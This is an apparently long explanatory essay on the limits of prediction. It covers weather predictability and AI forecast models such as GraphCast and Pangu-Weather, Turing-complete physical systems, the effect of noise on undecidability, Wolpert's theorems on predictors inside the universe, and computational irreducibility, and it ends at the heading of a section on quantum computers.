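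Under the k^(−3) law, an eddy's speed is proportional to its size, so eddies of every size turn over in the same time. Lilly's sum then becomes T(1 + 1 + 1 + ...), which grows without limit. Each halving of the smallest observed size extends the forecast by the same amount, as in ordinary chaos.

The real atmosphere seems to follow both laws. *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* (Judt, 2018) reports that the atmosphere's energy falls roughly as k^(−3) at the scale of large weather systems and as k^(−5/3) at smaller scales, which include groups of thunderstorms. To test how this affects forecasts, Judt ran a global model with a 4 km grid from pairs of starting states that differed only by random temperature noise, typically 0.01 °C.

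For the first two days the errors grew mainly through storms, as in k^(−5/3) turbulence. From day 2 to day 13 they grew along with the large weather systems, as in k^(−3) turbulence. Judt estimated a limit of two to three weeks for the lower atmosphere as a whole. This suggests that fast error growth at small scales soon removes the benefit of an extremely precise starting state, and slower growth at large scales then accounts for most of the two weeks.

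Other simulations give similar results. Vonich and Hakim cite experiments by Judt and Tobias Selz in which errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

### How much better could forecasts get?

Meteorologists often score a forecast by comparing its departures from the seasonal average with the observed departures. This score, the anomaly correlation, is 1 for a perfect forecast. They usually apply it to the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level, and consider a forecast useful while the score is above 0.6.

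In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues used this score to estimate how many days better measurements would add to a forecast. They ran the operational model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) from six dates, with ten slightly different starting states for each. The forecasts stayed useful for about 10 days when the starting states differed by as much as the uncertainty in real measurements, and for 13 to 15 days when they differed by a tenth as much.

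Zhang and colleagues estimate that reducing the starting error by 20 percent would extend forecasts by about a day, and halving it would extend them by two. But the benefit depends on the size of the weather feature. Even with a tenth of today's starting error, features smaller than 200 km became unpredictable in less than three days, and features smaller than 1,000 km in less than ten.

To find out what still better measurements would do, they fitted an equation to the growth of the error,

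dE/dt = (aE + b)(1 − E)

where E is the energy of the error as a fraction of its maximum. The term aE produces ordinary exponential growth, and the factor (1 − E) stops it at the maximum. The constant b represents errors coming up from small scales, so E starts to grow even if it is zero. With the fitted values, reducing the starting error further adds only hours or even minutes.

That last result is an extrapolation, because the main experiment tested only two sizes of starting error. It also assumes a perfect weather model. A single pair of runs with a different model and a 3 km grid showed similar error growth, which is somewhat reassuring, but even a 3 km grid is far too coarse to represent most of the eddies in Lorenz's argument.

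Researchers also disagree about how much small-scale errors matter in practice. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that errors in the large-scale pattern often limit forecasts of features between 10 and 1,000 km across.

Under the k^(−5/3) law, motions 1,000 km across are about ten times as fast as motions 1 km across, so a 10 percent error in the large motions is as big as the error from not observing the small ones at all. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) goes further. It used equations for two-dimensional flow without friction and found that interactions among many small motions can make the large-scale motion more predictable.

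### Starting states chosen in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit most directly. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model that Google DeepMind trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. It then uses its own predictions as input to forecast further ahead.

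Vonich and Hakim ran a two-day forecast from the ERA5 weather data for a particular time and compared it with the ERA5 data for the following two days. They calculated how a small change in each starting value would change the forecast's error, then adjusted all the values to reduce that error. After repeating this many times, they extended the forecast by three days and adjusted the starting values again.

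They did this for 732 starting times, midnight and noon on every day of 2020, fitting each to the following 14 days. At day 10, the average squared error was 86 percent lower than without the adjustments, so the typical error was about 63 percent smaller. Every forecast improved by at least 77 percent.

When the fitting was extended to 32 days for 61 of the starting dates, the anomaly correlation for the 500-hectopascal height stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and the forecasts still had detectable skill at 33 days. On average, these forecasts had about the same error on day 15 as ordinary GraphCast forecasts on day 5.

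None of these runs was a real forecast, since Vonich and Hakim fitted each starting state to the weather that came after it, which a forecaster doesn't yet know. The experiment shows that GraphCast can stay close to the real weather for about a month from some starting states, but it doesn't provide a way to find those states in time to use them.

It's also unclear how much closer these states are to the truth. An adjustment can reduce the forecast error by correcting the measurements or by compensating for GraphCast's mistakes. To tell these effects apart, Vonich and Hakim gave the 732 fitted states to Pangu-Weather, a Huawei AI model with a different design. The largest improvement was 21 percent, on day 4, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast that day. Some of the Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse.

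The test put the fitted states at a slight disadvantage, because Pangu-Weather can use only one of the two starting times and has a finer grid. Still, the difference suggests much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim had found similar improvements in both models in an earlier study of a single 2021 heatwave, but the larger sample did not confirm this.

Some of the adjustments do look like real corrections. On average, they strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other research suggests that this circulation is too weak in ERA5. But adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2 percent. Nearly all the improvement came from adjustments tailored to each date.

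Vonich and Hakim think the most natural explanation is that the atmosphere's large-scale motion is predictable for at least 30 days, and that fast-growing errors at small scales affect it only weakly. They point out that there were only about 1.6 percent as many adjustable starting values as values to match in the 32 days of weather, too few for the fit to have simply stored that weather.

But GraphCast is chaotic, with errors that double about once a day, so small adjustments to its starting conditions can greatly change its later course. Some of these adjustments may reproduce the effects of storms that nobody could have foreseen. If so, the model could fit 30 days of weather well even if no measurement could have supported a 30-day forecast.

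### AI models that predict the past

GraphCast is also poorly suited to testing Lorenz's argument, because its errors don't grow as the argument requires. Palmer describes a 2023 experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig compared Pangu-Weather, another machine-learning model, with ICON, a physics-based one. When they made the differences between starting states a thousand times smaller, the differences grew very rapidly in ICON, as Lorenz expected, but not in Pangu-Weather.

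*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for several other AI models. These models are still chaotic, but their small and large errors grow at the same exponential rate.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained AI models to predict the previous day's weather from the current day's. With ERA5 data, a model trained to predict forwards was useful for 9.1 days, compared with 6.5 days for the same kind of model trained to predict backwards.

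Running a physics-based model backwards magnifies errors explosively, as in the calculation of a copper ring's earlier temperature. So although it may seem odd that the past is harder to predict than the future, physicists would be more surprised that the backward model works at all.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain both results by the coarse-graining of the training data. ERA5 leaves out small features and some variables, and most AI models learn from snapshots taken 6 to 24 hours apart. The models therefore learn the behaviour of a smoother atmosphere, without the fast small-scale motions that make errors grow quickly in forward forecasts and explosively in backward ones.

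To test this, they used a toy atmosphere that Lorenz devised, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design on different selections of its data. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well, could predict the past and showed no butterfly effect. A network trained on every variable at every time step behaved much more like the real system, in that small errors grew rapidly and backward predictions diverged, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

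A network can forecast better with less complete data because it learns the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones without following each fast variable. In the toy atmosphere, errors in the slow variables grew about one-eighth as fast in the coarsest network as in the true system. Such a network underestimates how quickly uncertainty grows, but its single best guess can still be more accurate because it magnifies its own small mistakes more slowly.

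Pangu-Weather provides a test with real weather. It has four separately trained networks, which move the forecast forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Forecasters normally combine them to take as few steps as possible. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network alone, the 24-hour network's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network's for only 2.0. In the 1-hour network, small errors grew rapidly and spread from small scales to large ones, much as they do in a physics-based model.

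Part of this drop may come simply from taking more steps, since the 1-hour network needs 24 times as many to cover a day and each one can add an error. The network also produced small-scale variations that hardly exist in ERA5, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues treat as a warning sign. The toy atmosphere supports their explanation more strongly, because networks given only the slow variables mostly kept their smooth behaviour even with the shortest steps.

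If coarse-graining is why errors grow slowly in AI models, that slow growth is weak evidence about how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that AI models may lack the fast error growth because it hardly affects large-scale weather. They propose testing the fitted starting states in physics-based models, and using a model with a fine grid would be one way to decide between the two explanations.

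### What has changed in practice

The best current estimate of the atmosphere's true horizon is two to three weeks for large weather systems and a few days or less for small ones. This estimate comes from physics-based simulations. Real forecasts have not confirmed it, because no one can yet measure the atmosphere well enough to reach the limit.

Weather forecasts have improved steadily towards the limit of predictability. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (1982), Lorenz predicted that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. According to Zhang and colleagues, ECMWF's forecasts were useful for up to about ten days by 2019, compared with seven days three decades earlier.

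AI has so far improved the accuracy of forecasts and reduced the computing they need more than it has extended their range. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that AI models beat the best physics-based models on many common measures while using orders of magnitude less computing, and leading forecasting centres are putting them into operation. But Pangu-Weather's range of 9.3 days is close to the ten days that physics-based forecasts had already reached. AI models also have trouble with extremes more severe than any in their training data.

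Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from past records alone, but AI models now do so with about 40 years of data. One calculation had put the record needed at about 10³⁰ years, assuming that the forecaster would look for a past state of the atmosphere that closely matched the present one. AI models need far less data because they learn a general rule for how weather changes, and can apply what they learn from storms in one region to similar storms in another.

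Forecasters can also get more from the same measurements by giving probabilities, typically based on about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. Vonich and Hakim cite a study in which such forecasts had some skill for up to about 23 days. Palmer notes that the forecasts spread apart quickly on some days and slowly on others, so forecasters can judge how far ahead to trust them. Aid agencies now choose a probability of extreme weather in advance, and send food, water and shelter when the forecast probability exceeds it.

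## Are there physical questions that no predictor can answer?

Chaotic and turbulent systems are hard to forecast because nobody can measure their present state precisely enough. But in some idealised physical systems, no algorithm can predict the distant future in every case, even from an exactly known starting state. These systems can act as computers, so predicting them can be as hard as the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

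### The halting theorem

Suppose a program, H, takes the text of any program and any input, and always correctly outputs whether that program stops on that input. Someone could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D goes into an endless loop if H's answer is "yes", and stops if it is "no". When D runs on its own text, it therefore runs forever if H's answer is that D stops, and stops if H's answer is that D runs forever. H is wrong either way, so a program like H cannot exist.

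If a program stops, anyone can confirm this by running it for long enough. But a program that has run for a trillion steps may still stop at the next one. There is no general formula for how long to wait before concluding that a program will never stop, because such a formula would solve the halting problem.

Turing's proof used a simple imaginary machine. It has a finite number of internal states, a tape divided into cells that each contain a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The current state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and what the next state is. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape.

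A physical system is Turing-complete if its motion can carry out any computation. To prove that a system is Turing-complete, mathematicians match each configuration of a universal Turing machine to a state of the system, so that the system moves through these states in the same order as the machine's steps. The states that represent a stopped program form a region, which the system reaches exactly when the program stops. No algorithm can always tell whether the system will ever reach a given region, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

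### Storing a tape in a point

In 1990 and 1991 Cristopher Moore showed that very simple laws of motion can be Turing-complete. *Towards a Fluid Computer* (Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2024) explains the method. A point in a square has two coordinates with infinitely many digits each, so it can store a Turing machine's whole tape. Moore wrote the coordinates in base 3, using the digit 0 for a 0 on the tape and 2 for a 1. One coordinate holds the tape to the left of the head, and the other holds the rest.

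For example, suppose the tape from the head rightwards is 1, 0, 1 and then all 0s. The second coordinate is then 2/3 + 0/9 + 2/27 = 20/27. Moving the head one cell to the right multiplies this by 3 and drops the whole-number part, much as the doubling map does in base 2. The dropped digit becomes the first digit of the other coordinate. A full step of the machine cuts the square into a few blocks, stretches them and moves them around.

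Moore also asked whether a flowing liquid could compute. In 2021 Cardona, Miranda, Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas described an ideal fluid, one without viscosity, that can. Its flow is steady, meaning the velocity at each point never changes. A speck drifting in the fluid repeatedly crosses a certain disc, and its successive crossing points represent the steps of a computation. No algorithm can always tell whether a speck released at a given point will ever reach a given region.

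This fluid flows in a three-dimensional version of a sphere's surface rather than in ordinary space, and the mathematicians had to distort distances inside a doughnut-shaped part of it to make the flow obey the equations. A second construction works in ordinary space, but its flow has infinite energy, which Cardona and colleagues acknowledge is unphysical. In 2024 they listed two problems as open: whether a steady flow with viscosity can be Turing-complete in a closed space, and whether three or more bodies moving under gravity can be. A 2026 paper by Dyhr, Miranda and others presents Turing-complete steady flows with viscosity.

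### A material whose properties depend on a program

Undecidable questions can also concern a material's properties. The spectral gap of a quantum system is the energy needed to lift it from its lowest-energy state to the next one. In a gapped material, this energy stays above some fixed positive amount however large the sample is. A gapless material can absorb arbitrarily small amounts of energy if the sample is large enough. Much of a material's behaviour at low temperatures depends on whether it is gapped or gapless.

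*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) studies a square grid of identical particles that interact only with their neighbours. For every whole number n, it constructs an interaction rule that makes the material gapped if a universal Turing machine halts on input n, and gapless if it doesn't. An algorithm that could classify every such material as gapped or gapless would solve the halting problem.

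The construction stores a computation in the material's lowest-energy state, as a quantum superposition of every step. The particles also form a pattern of squares that never repeats exactly and contains squares of ever larger sizes. A copy of the computation runs along one edge of each square, with more tape and more time in larger squares. If the program stops, every square large enough for it to finish adds a little energy, and the number of these squares grows with the area of the grid. The added energy raises a gapless range of states, leaving a single lowest state with a gap above it. If the program never stops, the gapless range remains at the lowest energies, so there is no gap.

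Physicists often simulate samples of increasing size and extrapolate to a very large one. That method fails for some of these materials, because they can look gapless in every sample up to some enormous size and then suddenly develop a gap. No algorithm can calculate that size in every case.

Cubitt and colleagues describe their materials as highly artificial. Each particle must have a huge number of possible states, and nobody knows whether the result would still hold if the interactions changed slightly. The theorem also applies only to an infinitely large grid. Physicists can't use it to identify which real materials, if any, are hard to classify.

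### A billiard table that computes

*Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) gives a far simpler example, in which one ball on a flat table bounces off fixed walls without losing speed. Moore had suggested that billiards in three dimensions could compute, but thought two dimensions might be too few. Other researchers had used many balls or moving walls.

The ball's position as it crosses a line of length 1 records both the tape and the location of the head. If t₀ is the symbol in cell 0, t₁ the symbol to its right, t₋₁ the symbol to its left and so on, the tape is stored as the number

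x = 2(t₀/3 + t₋₁/9 + t₁/27 + t₋₂/81 + ...)

The line also contains a separate, smaller copy of itself for each cell that the head could be on. The copies get shorter towards the two ends of the line. When the head is on cell k, with k zero or more, the ball crosses at

1 − (2 − x)/3^(k+1)

Suppose cells 0 and 1 contain 1s and the rest contain 0s, so x is 20/27. The ball crosses at 47/81, or about 0.58, if the head is on cell 0, and at 209/243, or about 0.86, if it is on cell 1. To move the head from cell 0 to cell 1, the table must send a ball from 0.58 to 0.86. Dividing the position by 3 and adding 2/3 does this for every tape.

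Two curved walls can reduce the distance between parallel paths to a third. Each wall is part of a different parabola, and the two parabolas share a focus. The first wall directs the paths towards the focus, and the second makes them parallel again.

Reading a symbol is harder, because the symbol in cell k is stored in the (2k + 1)th digit of x. For cell 0, the balls that should read 0 arrive in one stretch of the line and those that should read 1 arrive in another, each a ninth of the line long. For cell 1, there are four stretches of each kind, alternating, each 1/243 of the line long. For cell k, there are 4^k stretches of each kind, each 3^(−3k−2) of the line long.

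The wall above the line slopes one way over the stretches for 0 and the other way over the stretches for 1, which sends the ball into a left-hand or a right-hand corridor. A slightly different slope also shifts the ball just enough to change the symbol. The tape has no end, so the wall must have infinitely many zigzags, with some for every value of k, and they get finer towards the two ends of the line. If the line were a metre long, the zigzags for cell 7 would be narrower than an atom, and those for cell 10 narrower than a proton.

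The corridors link a finite number of such lines, one for each internal state of the machine. If the program stops, the ball hits a final wall head-on, retraces its path to the start and repeats the trip forever. Otherwise, the ball never repeats its path. So no algorithm can always tell whether a ball's path is periodic, either.

Miranda and Ramos give an explicit design for their table, the starting point is a fraction that a computer can calculate exactly, and the ball goes through every step of the program. This rules out making a table undecidable by cheating, where a designer who somehow knew which programs stop could build the answers into the walls, and nobody else could predict where the balls would go.

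They argue that the result matters beyond idealised tables because smooth hills can approximate hard walls as closely as one likes. But the approximation is accurate only for a limited time, and the halting problem is about unlimited time, so the result doesn't prove that any particular smooth system is undecidable. They also suggest a link with near-collisions in astronomy, which they say is only an analogy.

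### How undecidability differs from chaos

Forecasts of a chaotic system eventually fail because the forecaster knows its starting state to only a limited number of digits. On the computing table, the ball starts at a known fraction such as 47/81, so the forecaster can calculate exactly where it will be after any given number of bounces. But no algorithm can always work out whether the ball will *ever* reach a particular place.

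Undecidability doesn't require exponentially growing errors. Most known universal Turing machines have positive topological entropy, meaning that the number of distinguishable paths grows exponentially with time, as it does in chaotic systems. But Cardona and colleagues note that some universal machines have zero topological entropy.

Undecidability is also a property of a whole family of questions. For any single ball, the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gets it right. The difficulty is knowing which one to trust. Proof can't settle every case either. Cubitt and colleagues show that for any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, there are particular materials for which nobody can prove from those axioms whether there is a gap.

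Chaos usually leaves long-run statistics predictable, but undecidability can make those unpredictable too. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2018), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, call this "Turing Chaos". They cite systems with a single variable and a computable law for which no algorithm can compute any of the possible long-run distributions.

### What noise does to a computing system

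Braverman and colleagues then prove that a little noise removes this obstacle. After each step, they move the system's state to a random point within a distance ε. For almost every ε above zero, an algorithm can compute the system's basic long-run distributions to any desired accuracy. The theorem covers systems with a computable law and a fixed number of variables that stay within a bounded range.

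Noise has this effect because it blurs any detail much finer than ε. On the billiard table, the fine details encode the distant parts of the tape, so a program that needs those parts no longer works. A noisy system also has only a finite number of basic long-run distributions, and they are far enough apart for an exhaustive search to find them.

Noise also changes which question is worth asking. If the random movements follow a bell curve, they can occasionally carry the state anywhere in its range, so the system will visit every region given unlimited time. It is then more useful to ask how often the system will be in a given region than whether it will ever get there, and the algorithm calculates how often. The same noise makes the system's next few steps harder to forecast.

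*Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (Braverman, Schneider and Rojas, 2019) explains the result in terms of memory. It defines a system's memory as the most information its state at one step can carry about its state at the next. For a variable between 0 and 1 with noise of size ε, this is roughly log₂(1/ε) bits. If the billiard ball were on a line a metre long and noise moved it by the width of an atom, its position could store about 33 bits, enough for a ten-digit number. Making the noise a thousand times weaker would add only ten bits.

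A system with limited memory has limited computing power, even if it can run forever. For example, a noiseless digital machine with s bits of memory has 2^s possible states, so within 2^s steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same cycle forever. Braverman and colleagues propose that every physical system has a similar limit, so that with s bits of memory it can solve only problems that an ordinary computer could solve with an amount of memory that grows as some fixed power of s.

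The general thesis has not been proved, but *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (Braverman, Rojas and Schneider, 2018) proves a version of it for systems with bell-curve noise and a law that is easy to compute. If ε is the scale of the noise, the memory needed to calculate the long-run distribution grows only as a power of log(1/ε), plus a very small amount that depends on the accuracy required. The paper also proves that no algorithm could do much better.

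Unlimited storage would avoid these limits. An ordinary computer works reliably despite noise, and it would be Turing-complete if someone could keep adding memory forever. One known system with a fixed number of variables can also run any computation despite noise, but only if its variables can grow without limit.

Real systems have finite memory and precision. *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) stresses that undecidability is a feature of the mathematical model, not of the physical object, and that every undecidable problem contains an infinity, such as infinitely many particles or digits. A real piece of material has a finite number of atoms, and an experimenter can measure its spectral gap. The theorems still matter because they rule out a general formula for the distant future of such models. They also show that a material's behaviour could in principle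 change abruptly at a certain size, even if studies of smaller samples gave no sign of it. For finite systems, the remaining difficulty is that an answer may take too long to calculate.

### Predictors inside the world

Wolpert's theorem about predictors that are part of the universe, described in the first section, applies even to a finite universe. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a simpler form of the theorem.

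Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device consists of two functions on U. The setup function, X, gives the device's configuration in each history, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion function, Y, gives its answer, "yes" or "no". The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?"

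This definition is very easy to satisfy. Suppose a device has a setup in which it always displays "no", and the sky happens to be cloudy in every history with that setup. The device then counts as correctly answering "Will the sky be clear?", although it did no forecasting.

Even so, no device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is your conclusion 'no'?" With that setup, its conclusion would have to be "yes" exactly when it was "no", which is impossible. Adding a second device to answer the question doesn't help, because the two together count as a new device that can't infer its own conclusion.

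Two devices also cannot infer each other if they are independent, meaning that each can have any of its setups regardless of how the other is set up. Suppose Alice's and Bob's devices could infer each other. Then Alice's would have a setup that makes its answer the same as Bob's, and Bob's would have a setup that makes its answer the opposite of Alice's. If Alice and Bob chose these setups at the same time, the two answers would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible. Therefore, at most one device in any group of independent devices can infer all the others.

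Wolpert also defined a stronger ability, modelled on a universal Turing machine. A device strongly infers another if it can fix the other's setup in any possible way and still give a correct answer about the other's conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are independent. A universe can therefore contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others.

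These theorems concern guaranteed correctness, and they rule out much less when a small chance of error is acceptable. In one of Wolpert's examples, each device has one setup for asking whether the other's answer is "yes" and another for asking whether it is "no". Both devices have the first setup 99.4 percent of the time, and each of the other three combinations occurs 0.2 percent of the time. Each device can then be right 99.8 percent of the time on the first question and every time on the second. The contradictory combinations still occur, but very rarely.

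The restriction is tighter if the setups are chosen by two independent coin tosses. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the product of the two devices' accuracies is at most 1/4. If the devices are equally accurate, each can be right at most three-quarters of the time, averaged over its two questions.

Under the theorems, the questions a device can't answer correctly may be unimportant. A predictor could be right about every eclipse and every storm, because the question it gets wrong may be about its own display. Wolpert accepts that the limits often don't matter in practice, since people usually want answers to particular questions, not to every possible one.

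### Doing the opposite of a prediction

Philosophers discussed a similar puzzle long before Wolpert. In 1965 Michael Scriven imagined a person who wants to do the opposite of whatever a predictor forecasts. Keeping the forecast secret may not help the predictor, because the person might repeat the predictor's calculation and then do something else. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the predictor and the person can't both have enough time, because each has to work through the other's calculation to finish their own. Either could still succeed against a slower opponent.

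Ismael's box with the red and green lights doesn't need to calculate anything, because the predictor has to feed its prediction into the box. A predictor can be right if it only writes its prediction down where it can't affect the box.

Even a public prediction can be right if it allows for its own effects. Wolpert criticises earlier arguments that overlooked this, and points out that engineers routinely deal with such effects using adaptive control. For example, suppose a traffic service announces that a fraction f of drivers will use a bridge. Some drivers avoid the bridge when they expect it to be busy, so the fraction that uses it is 0.9 − 0.8f. If the service announces 90 percent, only 18 percent use the bridge. If it announces 50 percent, the prediction comes true, because f = 0.5 solves the equation f = 0.9 − 0.8f.

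This works because the number of drivers changes gradually with the forecast, whereas the box switches abruptly between two responses.

### How much computing physics allows

A predictor inside the world also has limited energy and space. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how much computing a kilogram of matter could do if only the laws of physics limited it. Each operation must change the machine's state to one that is fully distinguishable from the last. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this of πħ/2E, where E is the machine's energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. By E = mc², a kilogram contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, compared with roughly 10¹⁶ for an AI chip today.

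Lloyd calculated the memory from the largest entropy that the kilogram could have in a volume of one litre, which is about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Reaching it would require turning the matter into radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees, and nobody knows how to build or control such a computer. The figures are upper limits on what engineers could achieve.

In 2002 Lloyd applied the same reasoning to the observable universe. The universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on about 10⁹⁰ bits since the Big Bang, or on about 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can store information too.

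The rough list of positions and velocities for the molecules in a cubic metre of air, 1.5 × 10²⁷ bits, would fill less than a ten-thousandth of the one-litre computer's memory. But Laplace's demon needs a record of everything. To store the exact state of the rest of the universe, a predictor would need at least as many distinguishable states as the rest of the universe has, so a small part of the universe can't store that state.

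The limit on operations also puts some decidable questions out of reach. A machine with 400 bits (50 bytes) of memory has about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ possible states. Its halting problem is decidable, because anyone can run it until it either stops or returns to an earlier state. In the worst case, this would take more steps than the universe has had time to perform. Some programs that run this long are still easy to predict. For example, a person can tell from reading a program that it counts from zero to its largest possible number and then stops.

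## Can the future be computed faster than it happens?

A forecaster who knows a system's exact state and the law that governs it can always compute its future one step at a time. The forecast is useful only if it is ready before the event, so it matters whether there is a method that skips some of the steps.

A planet's future position can be computed without calculating the steps in between. If a planet goes round its star in a circle every 100 days, we can find where it will be in 1,000,025 days by dividing that number by 100 and keeping the remainder, 25, which puts the planet a quarter of the way round from where it is now. This takes no longer than forecasting its position next week. Elliptical orbits need a slightly harder equation, but solving it is equally quick for any date.

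Chaotic systems can have shortcuts too. In the fish pond, the population after n weeks is sin²(2ⁿπx), where x describes the starting state. A forecaster with enough digits of x can therefore calculate the population in week 1,000 without calculating it for the weeks in between.

In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that for many systems, the only way to find out what they will do is to follow every step. He called these systems computationally irreducible.

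### Rules with and without a formula

Wolfram's main examples were cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update at once by the same rule. In the 256 "elementary" rules, the cells form a single row of 0s and 1s, and each cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours.

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. The pattern looks intricate, but it can be computed without simulating every step. After 2, 4, 8 or any other power of two steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells that many places away was 1 at the start. A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so seven of these jumps can replace a million steps.

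Under Rule 110, a 0 copies its right-hand neighbour, and a 1 stays 1 unless both its neighbours are 1s. A single 1 grows into 11, then 111, 1101 and 11111. Nobody knows a formula that gives the pattern at a later step without computing the steps in between. Computing a million steps one at a time takes about half a trillion cell updates.

Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is Turing-complete. *Threshold-based Network Structural Dynamics* (2021) explains that the starting row contains both a program and its input, and if the program stops, the cells settle into a state that repeats forever. Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* that irreducibility should be very widespread in nature.

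### From slogan to theorem

The claim that there is no shortcut to computing a system's future is hard to make precise. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) points out that for any single date, the fastest program is one that prints the answer, so the claim has to be about one program that works for every date. A machine can also run faster by any constant factor if it uses a bigger table of rules to do several steps at once, so only speedups greater than any constant factor should count as shortcuts.

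A program might also pass through states slightly different from the system's own and convert the last one into the right answer. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore call a system irreducible if every program that predicts it must produce data from which each earlier state can be calculated quickly. They prove that no program can predict such a system substantially faster than the best step-by-step simulation. But they leave open whether any particular system, including Rule 110, meets the definition.

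No predictor can work out, for every program and every input of length n, what the program will answer after n² steps while always taking far fewer than n² steps itself. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture and resembles that of the halting theorem. If such a predictor existed, a program could run it on itself and then give the opposite answer within n² steps. A particular program may still have a shortcut.

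Turing-completeness alone doesn't settle how hard a system is to predict, but writers often treat it as if it did. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) infers from Rule 110's Turing-completeness that a computer must simulate every step in sequence. However, *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) describes automata that can run any program but, if a standard conjecture holds, only inefficiently.

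A program's length does not determine how long it takes to run. A very short program can print a million rows of Rule 110, but there may be no fast way to compute the last row. Sornette and Osorio confuse length with running time when they write that most dynamical systems have been proved irreducible because no rule shorter than a system's output can generate that output.

### Would more processors help?

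A computer with many processors can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. With one processor per cell, it can update a whole row of Rule 110 in one round, but updating the row a million times this way would still take a million rounds.

Neary and Woods (2006) proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that predicting t steps of the rule is P-complete. This means that the problem is in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and that every other problem in P can be quickly translated into it. If parallel computers could predict Rule 110 in a number of rounds that grew only as a power of log t, they could speed up everything in P in the same way. Most complexity theorists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved the conjecture, which is called P ≠ NC and is separate from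 P ≠ NP.

Predicting several models of physical processes is also P-complete. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* lists sandpiles, spin flips in magnets and the growth of branching clusters as examples. It proves the same for lattice gases, which are rough models of fluids in which particles hop around a grid and collide. The proof arranges the particles to act as the wires and logic gates of a computer circuit, so predicting the gas means working out what the circuit does.

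P-completeness still allows large speed-ups. Under a stronger conjecture, the same paper shows that predicting t steps of a lattice gas takes at least roughly √t rounds. A million steps would then take at least about 1,000 rounds, so a thousandfold speed-up might be possible. Some starting states can be much easier to predict. For example, by storing and reusing results for blocks of cells, Bill Gosper's Hashlife program can run some regular patterns in the Game of Life, another Turing-complete automaton, billions of steps ahead in seconds.

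A small change to a rule can also make it much harder to predict. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) studies a majority-vote rule in which cells eventually freeze. Predicting it is easy on a line, but P-complete when the rule applies along the rows and columns of a two-dimensional grid.

### Will it ever happen?

Predicting whether a system will ever reach a given state is often harder than predicting where it will be after a given number of steps. *Complexity of the dynamics of reaction systems* (2019) studies a simplified chemistry in which the substances present at one step determine those present at the next. Predicting whether the system reaches a given state in k steps is P-complete, but predicting whether it ever does is PSPACE-complete.

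PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Simulating the chemistry needs little memory, because the computer only has to store the current state and count the steps. But 100 substances have about 10³⁰ possible combinations, and the system may pass through a large share of them before it repeats. If a PSPACE-complete problem could be solved in polynomial time, so could every problem in PSPACE, including all of NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. The conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists is therefore at least as safe as P ≠ NP, which implies it.

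*PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) connects this with the effect of noise on undecidable systems. A system is robust if every point it can reach with arbitrarily small errors at each step can also be reached without errors. Whether a robust system ever gets from one given point to another is decidable. If the answer also stays the same with errors of 2^(−q), where q is polynomial in the number of digits describing the two points, the problem is in PSPACE under mild conditions. Blanc proves that it is also as hard as any problem in PSPACE, so answering the question may still take an unreasonably long time.

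### Can a quantum computer skip ahead?

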